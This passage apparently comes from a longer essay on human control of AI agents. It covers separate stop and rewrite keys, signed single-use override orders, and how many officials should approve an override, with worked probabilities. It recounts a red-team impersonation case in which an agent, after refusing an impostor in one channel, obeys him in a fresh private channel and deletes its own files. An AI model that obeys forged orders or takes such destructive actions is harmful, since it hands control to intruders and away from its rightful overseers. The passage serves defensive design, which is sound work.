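A person who is allowed to stop an agent should not be able to rewrite it alone. In the hospital group, any pharmacist on duty could pause the agent, but only the pharmacy committee could change its purchasing goals. Engineers can enforce this by giving the two groups different keys.

Using separate keys to stop an agent and to change its goal does not keep those powers separate if the person who stops the agent can demand a new goal before restarting it. Restart conditions should therefore address only the fault that led to the stop. An official who suspended the agent because of a security flaw could require a repair and a test, but she would need separate authority to require the agent to use domestic suppliers.

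#### Verified orders

An agent has to confirm that an override comes from someone entitled to order it. The impersonation that Perez recounts comes from Shapira and colleagues' two-week study, in which twenty researchers tried to break agents running on a popular open-source program. One researcher changed his display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already refused his requests, Ash checked the account's permanent ID number and refused again. He then opened a new private channel. There, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and relied on his display name and tone to identify him.

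This time Ash obeyed him, even when he told it to delete its own files. The owner had given the agent permission to edit its own operating instructions, so deceiving the model was enough to take over its administration. The attack shows that a careful refusal in one place may offer no protection in another, although a single success can't establish how often such attacks work.

Putting the owner's ID number in the agent's standing instructions would help on Discord, but other services may have no equivalent. Shapira and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of identity or several independent checks. In the hospital group, the program could require a digital signature and verify it before the model reads the order. The signed order should specify the agent, the exact action and an expiry time. It should also carry a number that the program accepts only once, so an intruder cannot resend an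 old order.

The rightful holder of a key may still be mistaken, dishonest or under threat. The hospital group can reduce that risk by requiring more than one person to sign.

#### How many officials must approve

Suppose three officials can approve an override. Each has a 90% chance of being available in an emergency and a 5% chance of approving an unjustified request. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the officials act independently and that an unjustified request reaches all three.

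If any one official can approve, an override is impossible only when all three are unavailable:

1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

But a person with a bad request can keep asking until somebody agrees, which succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

If two must agree, the corresponding probabilities are

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

| Approval rule | Enough officials available | Unjustified request approved |
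|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring a second approval cuts wrongful approvals by about 95% and lowers availability by less than three percentage points. Requiring a third would make an override impossible in more than a quarter of emergencies.

The hospital group could set different rules for different interventions. Any one official could order a stop of up to an hour, since delay is dangerous and a brief mistaken stop is usually tolerable. Two would have to agree to extend it. Rewriting the agent's goal could require all three, because if one is unreachable, the other two can keep the agent stopped until she returns. If stopping the agent would endanger patients, two officials could activate a fallback goal that the group had already tested.

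The officials' errors may not be independent, especially if they all rely on the same information. Suppose one unjustified request in fifty comes with forged evidence that fools all the officials. The two-person rule would then wrongly approve about 2.7% of unjustified requests, and the three-person rule about 2.0%, instead of 0.7% and 0.01%. To protect against this, at least one official should check the evidence at its source, for instance by calling the wholesaler instead of reading the same alert as the others.
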